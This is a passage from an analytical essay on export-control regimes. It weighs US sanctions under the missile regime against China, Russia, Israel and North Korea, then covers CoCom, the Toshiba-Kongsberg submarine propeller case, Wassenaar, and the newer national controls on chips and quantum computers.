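The exemption is easy to defend, because a company that has obeyed its own government has done all that the regime requires, and allies would resent a system in which Washington could overrule their licensing decisions. The exemption also gives other states a reason to join, but a state can join in bad faith and get the same protection. In 1999, four years after Russia became a member, Congress narrowed the exemption, but only for former Soviet states. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear, Biological, Chemical, and Missile Proliferation Sanctions* (2010) explains that the exemption no longer covers bodies subordinate to the government of such a state if the president finds that this government knowingly transferred missile technology in violation of the guidelines.

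The law also defines "adherent" more narrowly than everyday usage does. A country must either take part in the regime or apply its standards under an international understanding with the United States. A promise a government makes on its own doesn't count, which soon mattered in the case of China.

### China's M-11 sales to Pakistan

The M-11 is a mobile, solid-fuelled missile that China developed for export. In April 1991 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had spotted launch vehicles for it in Pakistan.

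The US and Chinese governments disagreed about whether the regime covered China's M-11 missile. The M-11 had a range of about 280 km, just below the 300 km threshold. US officials argued that with a smaller warhead it could fly more than 300 km and still carry over 500 kg. The physics supports this argument because, at these distances, a missile's range grows roughly with the square of its speed when the engine cuts out. Going from 280 to 300 km therefore takes only about 3.5 percent more speed, which a somewhat lighter warhead can provide. The classification mattered legally because parts for the M-11 could trigger US sanctions only if the M-11 counted as a Category I missile.

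In June 1991 the Bush administration imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies, including the country's commercial satellite launch company. The sanctions blocked licences for missile technology, high-speed computers, and American satellites that China was to launch (Kan 1996, *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*). Bush had announced the measures on 27 May, together with his decision to renew China's normal trading status. The sanctions therefore did not affect China's access to the American market, which was worth far more than its satellite business.

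Secretary of State James Baker went to Beijing that November and came back with an oral promise that China would observe the guidelines. China put the promise in writing on 1 February 1992, and the United States waived the sanctions in March, nine months into their 24-month term. Newspapers were already reporting that China had delivered guidance units for the M-11 missile to Pakistan. Reports followed in December 1992 that analysts had seen perhaps two dozen M-11s there.

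US officials debated the evidence until August 1993, when the Clinton administration concluded that China had shipped M-11 equipment, though not complete missiles. It imposed Category II penalties on 11 Chinese bodies and Pakistan's defence ministry, and China threatened to abandon its promise. China stood to lose mostly launch business. A 1989 agreement allowed it to launch nine American-built satellites by the end of 1994, and a launch to high orbit cost about $40–50 million, so all nine would have brought in at most $450 million. By comparison, China had earned an estimated $3–3.5 billion in 1987 from selling longer-range missiles to Saudi Arabia.

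The sanctions also threatened American companies that wanted to sell satellites to China. Hughes Aircraft and Martin Marietta lobbied hard for relief, with the Commerce Department's support. Only a week after the announcement, an assistant secretary of state said Washington was ready at any time to discuss lifting the sanctions.

In October 1994, the United States agreed to lift the sanctions in exchange for China's promise not to export surface-to-surface missiles within the regime's main parameters. China also accepted the American argument that the regime covers any missile able to carry 500 kg for 300 km, whatever its advertised range.

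That was a real concession on the rules, but its effect on exports is harder to judge. According to Kan, up to 1996 the US government had made no finding that China had supplied anyone with complete missiles since the Saudi sale. But some intelligence assessments reportedly concluded that more than 30 complete M-11s had gone to Pakistan. Such a finding would have required the harsher Category I penalties, so officials trying to repair relations with Beijing had a reason not to make one.

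The flow of technology did not stop. In August 1996 the *Washington Post* reported that China was helping Pakistan build an M-11 factory, the only kind of export the guidelines forbid outright. In November 2000 the Clinton administration agreed to waive missile sanctions again and resume licensing satellites for launch in China, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). By September 2001 Washington had found that China had violated that agreement, and it imposed sanctions on a Chinese metallurgical company for supplying Pakistan with Category II items, according to the Congressional Research Service (2001).

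Bowen attributes the gap between what China said and what it did to the country's fragmented political and military system, in which arms-trading companies could act with relative impunity. Kan notes that the 11 bodies on the 1993 list came under the direct control of the State Council, China's cabinet. Both can be true, since a company owned by the cabinet may have powerful allies elsewhere. But weak control is a less convincing excuse when the government itself disliked the rule. A Chinese vice foreign minister complained in 1995 that the regime restricted missiles but not fighter aircraft, which can carry the same warheads. China exported missiles, while the United States and its allies dominated the trade in aircraft.

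### Russian rocket engines for India

India wanted cryogenic engines, which burn liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen stored at very low temperatures, to lift heavy satellites into high orbits. The Bush administration persuaded France not to sell rocket engine technology to India's space programme, as the regime's founders had intended members to do with one another. But a Soviet agency, Glavkosmos, agreed to supply the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) with two engines and the technology to make more. In June 1990 the Soviet government had promised to follow the regime's guidelines, and it regarded the contract as consistent with that promise.

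The MTCR's members concluded otherwise. They could reach a joint judgement because neither the Soviet Union nor, later, Russia had yet joined and gained a veto. They urged Moscow to drop the deal, but only the United States imposed penalties. On 11 May 1992 it imposed a two-year ban on licensed exports to Glavkosmos and ISRO, imports from them and government contracts with them. The State Department's *US Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups* (1992) says Washington had told both governments it could consider a waiver if they ended the deal.

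The earlier sanctions did not end the dispute over Russia's rocket engine sale. Bowen finds that pressure produced nothing concrete in the last months of the Bush presidency, chiefly because Russia's arms industry was strong enough to resist. The Clinton administration kept up the threats. In June 1993 it imposed new sanctions on more Russian enterprises, then suspended them for a few weeks while talks continued. A senior official quoted by Dybvik (1993), in *Rocket Engine Sale Stalls Russian Premier's Visit*, said the Russian prime minister wanted to come to Washington to discuss space cooperation but could not do so until the dispute was settled.

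In July Russia gave way and agreed to follow the MTCR guidelines and to sell India finished engines but no further technology or production facilities. In return it would gain entry to the commercial satellite launch market and a part in the American space station.

Yuri Koptev, the head of the Russian Space Agency, told parliament that good relations with the United States would bring in about $600 million, compared with $350 million from honouring the Indian contract. He also said that cancellation would remove a potential competitor from the launch market, according to the India Environment Portal's *Russia's selfish volte face* (1993). The sums were less certain than Koptev made them sound. The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026) values the contract at only $120 million, which would make the exchange even better for Russia. But the United States had granted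 only a limited right to bid for launches, and analysts thought India might claim up to $500 million in compensation. Continuing to supply engines presumably reduced that risk.

Koptev still had to get the exporter, Glavkosmos, to obey. It replied that it would keep fulfilling the contract until the government decided otherwise, and that it had already handed over about 80 percent of the technology. An American diplomat quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Up in Arms About Cancellation of Rocket Deal* said India couldn't complete the engines without the rest. Speier later told the Senate that transfers had continued after the 1993 agreements, reportedly leaving the work 60 to 80 percent complete. Since Glavkosmos was already claiming 80 percent before the agreement took effect, the later figure doesn't show how much was transferred afterwards.

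India had to change its plans but lost less than the headlines suggested. Russia supplied seven flight engines and a ground unit. The Takshashila Institution's *India Russia Space Cooperation* credits them with making India's first heavy launcher possible. India also sped up work on its own engine, as FlightGlobal reported at the time.

A group of 60 scientists, many of them American, questioned whether any of this made the world safer. They pointed out that no country had ever used a liquid-hydrogen engine in a ballistic missile. The fuel cannot be stored in a missile that is waiting to be launched. The counterargument is that the regime controls rockets according to their capability, and Bowen notes that India had a history of moving technology from its civilian to its military programmes. The scientists still seem to have the stronger argument about the engine itself. The case is therefore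 a better test of whether Washington could change Russia's behaviour than of whether doing so slowed an Indian missile.

### Israel, South Africa and North Korea

Israel gave way much faster. In 1991 Washington had evidence that Israeli organisations were passing rocket technology to Armscor, South Africa's state arms company. It threatened to penalise those involved and to reduce defence business with other Israeli firms. Israel, which relied on American arms for its military edge over its neighbours, agreed that October to follow the guidelines and ended its missile work with South Africa.

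The threat of sanctions changed the seller's policy, so the United States sanctioned only the buyer, Armscor, for two years, although both sides had taken part in the trade. South Africa abandoned its space launcher in 1993, but by then Washington had also pressed it on other grounds, including the project's poor economics.

The sanctions failed most clearly with North Korea. In 1992 the United States sanctioned it twice, first for missile trade with Iran and then for missile trade with Syria, and penalised the buyers as well. North Korea went on selling Scud missiles and the means to make them. It was already under a comprehensive embargo, so two more years without American contracts and licences made no difference, and missiles were one of its main sources of foreign currency. Bowen calls the penalties largely symbolic. In April 1996 the Clinton administration opened direct talks, and that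 November North Korea cancelled a missile test, reportedly under American pressure, but its missile exports remained a problem.

| Case | US measure | What the target stood to lose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, M-11 technology to Pakistan, 1991–92 | Sanctions on two firms in June 1991; waiver in March 1992 | Satellite launches, fast computers | Written promise to follow the guidelines; reports of further deliveries |
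| China, same trade, 1993–94 | Category II sanctions on 11 bodies in August 1993; agreement to lift them in October 1994 | Launches at about $40–50 million each | China accepts the US reading of range and payload; technology still flows |
| China, same buyer, 2000–01 | Waiver in November 2000; sanctions on one firm in September 2001 | Satellite licences | Washington finds new Category II transfers within ten months |
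| Russia, engines for India, 1992–93 | Bans on exports, imports and contracts in May 1992; further sanctions, suspended, in June 1993 | About $600 million in space business, against a $350 million contract | Russia sells the engines and agrees to withhold the remaining technology |
| Israel, rocket technology to South Africa, 1991 | Threat of sanctions | Defence business and US arms | Israel follows the guidelines and ends the trade |
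| South Africa's Armscor, as buyer, 1991 | Two-year sanctions | US contracts and licences | South Africa gives up its launcher in 1993, for several reasons |
| North Korea, Scuds to Iran and Syria, 1992 | Sanctions on sellers and buyers | Almost nothing | Exports continue |

### Membership as a reward

Russia's bargain involved two rewards. Launch contracts and work on a space station come in over many years, and the United States can withhold them if the other side cheats. A country receives membership of the regime once, and the other members cannot take it back.

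Until 1993, membership did little to help a country obtain rockets, because the United States presumed against exporting items on the annex even to fellow members. The Clinton administration changed this policy in September 1993. A country could join if it had effective export controls and gave up its "offensive" missiles, and it could keep its civilian rockets. As a member, it could apply to buy American space technology. Bowen compares this with the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries renounce nuclear weapons and receive help with nuclear power, though the missile regime had no inspectors.

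Several members of Congress objected, including Senators John McCain and Jeff Bingaman. Other critics warned that the regime was turning into a "missile supermarket" that countries would join to build larger rockets. The worry was reasonable, since the regime covers space launchers because their technology can also be used in missiles.

Argentina got the worst terms, giving up its space launcher as well as its missile, because it joined the regime in 1993, just too early to benefit from the new policy. It had announced the end of the Condor II missile in 1990, which Bowen credits mainly to the members' technology embargo and American diplomacy. The sanctions law can't have contributed much, because Congress didn't pass it until that November. American officials also argued that small countries lose money on space launchers, and the Pentagon later had the RAND Corporation, a research organisation,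 set out that argument in detail.

Brazil waited and did better, because it kept its satellite launcher. The embargo had nearly halted work on the launcher by cutting off technology, expertise and investment, although Brazil reportedly found some guidance equipment on the black market. Brazil gave up its military missiles, passed an export control law and joined the regime in 1995, after which it could buy parts for a rocket its members had spent years trying to stop. The same year, Washington waived sanctions on Russia and Brazil over a transfer of launcher technology between them, partly because it wanted Russia to join.

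South Africa joined shortly before Brazil. It said it scrapped its launcher because the market already had cheaper rockets and because ending the project would open the way to membership, and so to sensitive technology. The first reason may have been enough, since Taiwan and South Korea suspended launcher projects after hearing the same economic argument, and neither was a member then. It is easiest to persuade a government with a reward when it already has its own reasons for giving something up.

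Ukraine wanted to join on the same terms as Russia, which had been allowed to keep its long-range missiles. Washington insisted that Ukraine give up its Scuds, Ukraine refused, and the talks stalled. Having made an exception for Russia, the largest supplier, the United States found it harder to hold Ukraine to the rule. The members finally approved Ukraine's entry in 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) and International Code of Conduct*.

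India took the longest to move from sanctions to membership. It was under US sanctions as a buyer in 1992 and joined in 2016, with its ballistic missiles intact. Bowen believed in 1997 that the embargo had slowed India's missile programme considerably, but India had started before the regime existed and had learned to make much of what it could no longer buy. By the time it joined, excluding it had become less useful, and its restraint as a possible exporter mattered more. The 1990 law exempts sales to end users in adherent countries, so once India was a member, a foreign company could sell it, without penalty under that law, the engine technology that had brought sanctions on Glavkosmos.

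Membership therefore removes a penalty and grants a reward at the same time. If the new member hasn't really changed its policy, the United States has given up much of its leverage, as it discovered with Russia. Cortright and Lopez, in *Bombs, Carrots, and Sticks*, worry more generally that some states may come to respect non-proliferation standards only in return for rewards. They still conclude that rewards are sometimes more effective than sanctions, and cite the nuclear restraint of South Africa, Argentina and Brazil.

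### Why some targets gave way

These cases are a biased sample of what sanctions can do. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* argues that states which depend on the United States are mostly deterred from starting nuclear programmes, so sanctions are imposed on the states least likely to yield. If missile exporters behave similarly, the law has deterred some sales before anyone attempted them.

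Among the visible cases, dependence on the United States explains the extremes. Israel gave in to a threat because it had a great deal to lose, while North Korea ignored the penalties because it had nothing to lose. Dependence explains China's response less well, because China relied heavily on American trade but the sanctions touched only a small part of it. Cortright and Lopez report that Clinton administration officials came to doubt that further penalties would help, partly because the Chinese companies involved did no business with the United States. A country's general dependence matters only if the sanctioning government is willing to use it, and neither Bush nor Clinton was prepared to risk the whole trading relationship over missile parts for Pakistan.

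A linked reward seems to have been decisive for Russia, since the same sanctions achieved little in 1992, before the United States had firmly offered access to the launch market and the space station. Reward and penalty are hard to separate completely here, because keeping Russia out of the launch market until it complied could also be called a penalty. China was also offered a linked reward, in the form of satellite launches, and accepted it three times while the technology transfers continued. The outcomes may have differed partly because Russia could still sell India the engines, whereas China was being asked to stop helping a close partner against a common rival.

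Whether a government keeps its promise to restrict exports depends partly on whether it can control its exporters. Israel could stop its own state-linked firms, but when Koptev signed an agreement in Washington, Glavkosmos rejected it within days. If a government cannot or will not control the exporter, a reward secures only a statement of policy, so it is safer to offer a reward that continues for years than one given all at once.

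Speier later examined the American record in a RAND study with Brian Chow and Rae Starr. According to the synopsis on Blackwell's, the study recommends three principles. A penalty should leave the target "worse off", taking away more than it gained from the forbidden act. Sanctions should be automatic, with a tighter process for making findings and no waivers. The government should also have specialised staff to design sanctions and oversee their use.

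The first principle fits the cases well. North Korea's missile sales earned far more than the sanctions cost it, while Israel's dealings with South Africa could not have been worth its defence relationship with Washington. But a penalty larger than the gain is not enough if the exporter doubts that it will ever pay in full. Suppose that a sale is worth B and the full penalty would cost L. Washington makes a finding with probability q, and the exporter expects to serve only a fraction w of the term. The sale stops being worthwhile when

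q × w × L > B

If half of such sales lead to a finding and the exporter expects to serve 40 percent of the term, the full-term penalty has to be worth five times the sale to deter it. These assumptions are plausible. The first sanctions on China lasted nine months of a 24-month term, or 38 percent, and the second finding came about nine months after the reports of missiles in Pakistan.

The 1990 law makes penalties compulsory once the president has made a finding, so a president who wants to avoid them can delay the finding. The argument that automatic sanctions raise both q and w is therefore strong only for cases in which a finding has been made.

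Abolishing waivers is more doubtful, because a waiver was usually what Washington could offer in exchange for concessions. It offered one to Russia and India in 1992, and it relaxed sanctions in exchange for China's written promise that year and China's concession on range and payload in 1994. A penalty that must run for two years whatever the target does gives the target no reason to change its behaviour during that time. The study's other proposal, that the president certify improved behaviour before lifting certain continuing sanctions, would deal better with the Chinese case, in which the United States lifted the 1991 sanctions in exchange for a letter while its own officials were reading reports of new deliveries.

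A reward R for stopping changes the condition to q × w × L + R > B. By Koptev's figures, R was $600 million and B was $350 million, so Russia had reason to stop even if the penalty cost it nothing. But the reward could work only if Washington could tell whether the transfers had ended, and in Russia's case it apparently could not tell in time.

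## Controls on the Soviet Union and the looser arrangement that followed

Two years before the missile law of 1990, Congress had put penalties behind another regime that had none, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. The United States and its allies used CoCom to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc between 1949 and 1994. CoCom couldn't punish anyone either, but its members had agreed, as the MTCR's never have, that any of them could object to another's sale and expect to stop it.

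### A committee in Paris

CoCom started work on 1 January 1950 with seven members and ended with 17, covering most of NATO as well as Japan and Australia. It had no treaty, and the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, doubted in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979) that the founders had ever written their agreement down. The members kept their proceedings secret, partly because publicity might have forced some governments to withdraw, either under domestic pressure or because the controls conflicted with their own laws.

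CoCom's members kept three lists: weapons, nuclear materials and reactors, and dual-use industrial goods such as computers, jet engines and machine tools. Most of the arguments were about the industrial list, which had three grades. Members needed CoCom's permission to sell anything in the top grade. They could sell goods in the middle grade up to a fixed quantity, and goods in the bottom grade if they monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale.

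A company that wanted to sell an item on CoCom's embargo list applied to its government, which took the request to a weekly meeting in Paris. Every member had to agree, so any one of them could block the sale. The MTCR's consensus rule, by contrast, favours the seller.

In practice the members refused few requests for exceptions. In 1977 they turned down 31 of 1,087, and the United States had objected to 30 of the 31. The United States also made the most requests, because American firms led the world in computers. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, as relations with Moscow improved.

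A government that lost the argument in CoCom could still go ahead with an export by declaring a national interest. According to a State Department official, this happened only about 12 times in 30 years, which is impressively few for a body without penalties. But the Office of Technology Assessment adds that governments far more often avoided bringing awkward cases to CoCom. When Britain first proposed selling Harrier jets to China, for example, it dealt with other governments directly.

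Each member enforced the controls through its own customs officers, police and courts. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, describes how this could badly disadvantage an honest applicant. In 1976 the Cyril Bath Company, an American toolmaker, asked to sell the Soviet Union ten presses for forming metal. The US government first refused, then changed its mind because a French firm already sold similar machines there, and sent the case to CoCom in Paris. The French had never asked CoCom about their sales and would not admit to them. CoCom rejected the American request because, officially, no comparable machine was available.

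### American aid and American parts

The United States had a great deal of influence over its allies when CoCom began. In 1949 it gave Western Europe $6.3 billion in aid, more than three times the value of Western Europe's trade with the East. Congress tried to use this influence in the Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act of 1951, known as the Battle Act, which threatened a state sanction, the end of aid, against any country that let strategic goods go to the Soviet bloc.

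No president cut off aid under the act. The Office of Technology Assessment could not tell whether the threat had worked or whether Washington had avoided confrontations, though its own account supports the second explanation. The act let the president continue aid to a country that had shipped embargoed goods if cutting it off would clearly harm American security, and a CoCom exception gave him grounds to do so. The United States therefore sometimes approved a sale as an exception to avoid having to punish an ally.

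The act may have had some effect through publicity. Each year the State Department had to tell Congress which countries had sold what, and for how much. Some allies may have limited their sales to stay out of the report.

By 1955 American aid had fallen to $2 billion, less than Western Europe's trade with the East. CoCom still lasted almost another 40 years, so aid can't have been the only reason its members cooperated. In interviews in the late 1970s, West German and French officials still called CoCom useful and accepted the need to keep military technology from Moscow. They were less committed to the controls on dual-use goods. "When the real interests of a country are concerned, CoCom doesn't matter," a French spokesman said.

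Re-export licences gave the United States a more lasting source of pressure. Under American law, the Commerce Department kept control over certain goods even after a foreigner had bought them. A French company that wanted to resell an American computer to Hungary had to apply to Washington as though it were an American company. No other member had such a rule, and several thought it infringed their sovereignty. French officials also suspected that Washington delayed their licences to help American competitors. Some of the delay was due to inefficiency, and GAO found American officials who didn't know that CoCom's requests had deadlines.

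Re-export licensing could not cover a product with no American content, and by the 1980s Europe and Japan made a lot of advanced machinery of their own.

### Propellers for Soviet submarines

In 1980 a Soviet trade organisation looked for machines that could cut quieter submarine propellers. According to Wrubel, a spy ring in the US Navy had warned Moscow that the Americans were tracking its submarines by their propeller noise. The organisation approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow, which brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba.

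Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four milling machines for about $4–5 million each. The machines could move a cutting tool along nine axes at once, which the complicated curves of a quiet propeller require. Kongsberg Trading, part of a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computers to guide them. The parties signed five contracts in 1981, including two that paid Wako Koeki a finder's fee.

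CoCom's rules banned such a sale, so the sellers' papers falsely described machines with two axes, bound for a civilian plant in Leningrad. Japan's trade ministry, which had 34 inspectors for all its CoCom work, didn't question the licence or notice that a different machine had left the country. Engineers from Japan and Norway then made six trips to the Soviet Union to install the equipment, some of it at a naval shipyard. In 1984 Toshiba Machine sold four more propeller machines, each with five axes.

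Toshiba had turned down Soviet approaches before. Lind and Mastanduno (2025) report in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that the company reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling the Soviets similar equipment in violation of CoCom's rules. France later said that its machines were only "slightly above" the limits and that CoCom didn't work very well anyway. This is how restraint breaks down in the supplier's game, except that a rival company learned of France's cheating before any government acted on it.

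The Japanese sale was discovered by luck. According to Japanese officials, in December 1985 Wako Koeki's Moscow manager threatened to reveal the sale unless he was paid, then wrote to CoCom when he received nothing. Pentagon officials say they pieced it together from a series of clues. Either way, Western governments apparently didn't notice the sale for about four years, and the public learned of it only in April 1987, from a Detroit newspaper.

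Estimates of the damage varied widely. One Pentagon official thought the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development and that the United States would have to spend $25–30 billion to catch up. *The Return of Export Controls* (Bown 2023) cites an estimate of $8 billion. Japan disputed the American view, and Soviet engineers had also made their own advances, so the machines probably don't account for all the improvement.

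### What the allies did, and what Congress did

Norway closed Kongsberg Trading, charged its manager with giving false information, and began reviewing every export licence the group had received since 1970. It also proposed a law that would give prosecutors ten years instead of two to bring a case. Its licensing office had six officials, and the government planned to increase the staff by half.

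Japan barred Toshiba Machine from all trade with the Soviet bloc for a year. C. Itoh, the trading company that had handled the export, lost the right to sell machine tools there for three months. Police arrested two Toshiba Machine employees, and the chairman and president of the parent company resigned, although nobody had shown that they knew of the sale. Japan raised the maximum prison term from three years to five and planned to more than double its inspectors, to 80. Its export law had been written to protect the economy, but according to the National Academies, the 1987 amendments also allowed the trade ministry to restrict exports for international security.

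The courts were gentler. They fined the company $15,000, less than a tenth of one percent of the price of the four nine-axis machines.

Members of Congress had already smashed Toshiba stereos with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. In June 1987 the Senate voted to ban all imports from Toshiba, Kongsberg and their affiliates for two to five years. The Reagan administration objected that other countries might retaliate and that allies might become less willing to participate in CoCom. American companies including IBM, General Electric and Hewlett-Packard also lobbied against the ban. Toshiba employed about 4,000 Americans, and Apple relied on it for a printer that nobody else made.

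The final law, in August 1988, was much milder. It banned imports for three years, but only from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg Trading, and Norway had already closed Kongsberg Trading. The parent companies lost US government contracts for three years, with exceptions for goods that the military needed, such as Kongsberg's Penguin missiles. Toshiba sold billions of dollars' worth of goods in the United States, which should have made sanctions easy, but the United States also depended on Toshiba.

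Congress also provided for future cases. For violations after 23 August 1988, the U.S. Code requires the president to sanction a foreign company for two to five years if it breaks its own country's CoCom controls and the breach substantially improves Soviet capabilities in a critical field such as submarines or missiles. The attorney general can also sue the company for the cost of restoring the military balance. As in the later missile law, a company is exempt if its government knowingly approved the sale.

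Wrubel argued that the United States should impose sanctions only if Japan's punishment was weaker than what an American company would have faced. By that test, the $15,000 fine strongly supported American sanctions, but the year-long trade ban, which cost Toshiba Machine millions, weighed heavily against them. Bown raises the separate objection that heavier penalties for selling listed items make allies less willing to add new ones. Members could veto additions, so they could protect their companies from American sanctions by keeping the list short. Nobody found out how serious this problem was, because the Berlin Wall fell the following year.

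American pressure clearly influenced Japan and Norway. Their main reforms came in 1987, while Congress was still threatening to close the American market and more than a year before it imposed any penalties. Embarrassment and self-interest also played a part, particularly for Norway, which bordered the Soviet Union. Reform had begun before the scandal. The National Academies describe an American campaign to revive CoCom that started in 1981 and included the first ministerial-level meeting in 25 years. The campaign improved CoCom's lists and secretariat, but Japan still had too few inspectors to notice the export of a nine-axis machine.

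The investigations also revealed that Kongsberg had been working with toolmakers in France, West Germany, Italy and Britain since the early 1970s to sell sensitive equipment to the Soviets. The allied governments looked into this and found more offences. The Norwegian inquiry led to the arrest of four executives at Forest-Liné, a French company that had sold the Soviets machines for making parts of military aircraft.

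### Three lessons for controls on China

Lind and Mastanduno, political scientists at Dartmouth College, draw three lessons from CoCom for American controls on China: the list of controlled goods grows, the target gets much of the technology anyway, and the allies quarrel. They expect all three problems to be worse this time.

Control lists grow partly because civilian and military technology are hard to separate. In 1976 a Pentagon task force recommended controlling the know-how behind products more than the products themselves. It also saw a case for restricting ordinary commercial computers, on the grounds that using them would prepare Soviet society for more advanced technology. Political crises also made the lists grow. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in 1979 in trucks from a factory with Western equipment, and the United States then pressed its allies to restrict personal computers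 sold in ordinary shops. Lind and Mastanduno see the same process in the chip controls, which the Biden administration introduced as a "small yard" with a high fence and then widened in 2023 and 2024. A former official told them about fighting every day to keep the yard small.

The growth was more in American controls than in allied ones, though. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, CoCom's embargo list shrank from 285 items in January 1952 to 149 in 1976, although these counts are only a rough guide because one item can cover much more than another. In the late 1980s the American control list had 214 categories, and according to Wrubel only 124 of them matched CoCom's. The allies could block additions to the common list but not to the American one. This lesson applies most strongly to controls that one country writes alone, as the United States has mostly done with chips.

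The evidence that technology leaked is strong. The KGB set up a directorate in 1963 to acquire Western equipment, and by the early 1980s about 1,000 of its officers worked on this worldwide. A deputy director of the CIA said in 1982 that the Soviets had obtained about 75 percent of their militarily significant Western technology through their intelligence services. They could buy much of the rest openly or read about it.

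In Lind and Mastanduno's view, the Soviet Union's own economy held it back. Factory managers had quotas to meet and no reason to risk trying something new. At one chemical plant, the managers made the British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three turns anticlockwise. Chinese firms, by contrast, compete for customers and learn fast. After losing access to the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC used an older type to make advanced processors for Huawei.

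Lind and Mastanduno go further and suggest that scarcity may be speeding up Chinese innovation. Their main example is DeepSeek, whose 2025 AI model rivalled American ones with far fewer and weaker chips. That shows that a good team can manage with limited hardware, but not that it would have done worse with more chips. One expert they quote estimated that a Chinese firm might need 3,000 of the weaker chips to do the work of 1,000 unrestricted ones.

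The worst allied quarrel was over a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, the United States imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union and extended them to European companies working on the pipeline. Margaret Thatcher, usually Washington's closest ally, said that Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend". European governments told their companies to ignore the American order and honour their Soviet contracts, and the embargo hardly affected the Soviet Union.

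That dispute broke out among governments that shared a nearby enemy and did at most 10 percent of their trade with the Warsaw Pact. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it can retaliate by withholding critical minerals. This lesson is probably the most convincing of the three, because it depends more on trade figures and geography than on a guess about how Chinese engineers will respond. The Netherlands did still agree to limit its chip equipment exports, but only "under significant duress", according to a former Biden official.

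### How far behind the embargo kept Soviet electronics

The best case for CoCom is in computing and electronics, where the Soviet Union never caught up. Philip Hanson, who wrote a leading study of Soviet technology imports, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export control work, said controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years.

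The scale of Soviet spying supports this view, since the Soviet Union would not have assigned 1,000 intelligence officers to obtain technology it could easily buy. Theft was also a poor substitute for trade, because a stolen machine came without the maker's engineers and often without reliable manuals. By the time Soviet engineers had copied a Western chip factory, the West had moved on to a better one. Some of the stolen technology didn't work at all, because a Soviet source had revealed what the KGB was looking for and the United States had arranged for the KGB to receive sabotaged equipment and faulty designs.

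The embargo and the planned economy may therefore have reinforced each other. A more efficient economy would have made better use of stolen machines, and even the Soviet economy would have gained more from machines that came with Western technicians. But the chemical plants are an awkward case for CoCom's defenders, because the Soviets had Western suppliers on hand there and still depended on foreign help afterwards. The same would probably have happened to some extent in electronics.

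We can't tell from these numbers how much each factor mattered. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. Mountain's estimate of two to five years, published between those dates, doesn't fit that trend, so the two estimates must have measured different things. Both also came from officials with a stake in the controls. CoCom seems to have delayed Soviet electronics by some years, on top of the lag that would have existed anyway.

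### Wassenaar: telling the others afterwards

CoCom closed on 31 March 1994, after the collapse of the Soviet bloc it had targeted. Its members kept many of its controls in national law until the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996. Wassenaar included Russia and several of its former allies. It names no target country, though most members had states such as Iran and North Korea in mind.

They also gave up the veto over one another's sales. Each government now decides alone what to license. Every six months, the members exchange information on deliveries of major weapons, such as tanks and combat aircraft, to countries outside the group. For the more sensitive dual-use goods, a member has up to 60 days to tell the others that it has approved a sale another member recently refused. Under the MTCR's no-undercut rule, it would have to consult before approving the sale.

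Such a report can embarrass a government, but by then the buyer may already have the goods. Lind and Mastanduno add that Russia has used the exchange of information to gather intelligence.

Changes to the lists still require unanimity, so any member can block a new control, though members can no longer veto each other's sales as they could under CoCom. This did little harm while the members broadly agreed. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it blocked most proposals to control new technology, including quantum computers and equipment for making advanced chips. Members adopted only minor and editorial changes in 2022 and 2023.

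### Matching controls outside the regime

Several governments responded by putting the blocked proposals into their own law. Spain controlled quantum computers that had more than 34 qubits (the basic units of quantum computing) and error rates below a set limit. The Netherlands controlled equipment for making advanced chips, and the United States controlled AI chips. Britain and Canada introduced corresponding rules in 2024. The limits on quantum computers were so similar across countries that science journalists wondered where they had come from. The British government declined to explain, citing national security.

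The United States then gave other governments an incentive to adopt similar controls. In September 2024 BIS introduced new controls on quantum computers, chip-making equipment and related technology, but waived the licence requirement for many exports to countries with equivalent controls. Matching the American rules made trade easier for a country's own companies, and the only loss from not matching them was licence-free access to the newly listed goods. In November 2025 the European Union added many of the blocked items to its common dual-use list, which applies in all 27 member states.

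As of 2026, Russia can still veto additions to Wassenaar's lists, as Bromley and Maletta describe, but it can no longer keep those items off the lists of most major Western suppliers. These governments got around the veto without expelling Russia or sanctioning anyone for refusing to join them. It helped that most of them had already supported the same proposals in Wassenaar.

Coordinating decisions is harder than agreeing on a list. The governments have no equivalent of the weekly meeting in Paris, where one could object to another's sale, and they act at different times. When Washington announced its chip controls before its partners were ready, Chinese firms used the gap to stockpile lithography machines. Governments can also apply the same list differently. European governments resist singling out a country, and Japan avoids naming China in its rules. Lind and Mastanduno found in 2025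 that South Korea had passed no chip controls of its own, although its companies had cut their exports of advanced chips to China to comply with American law.

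## What controls achieved with and without sanctions

Nobody can observe how many countries would have built long-range missiles if the MTCR had never existed. An analyst can count the programmes that ended after 1987, but some would have ended anyway, and programmes that never began can't be counted. Sanctions are even harder to judge, because governments mostly impose them on targets that have already ignored milder pressure. Their success rate can therefore be low because the targets are difficult, even if sanctions work better than the alternatives.

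### Verdicts on the missile regime

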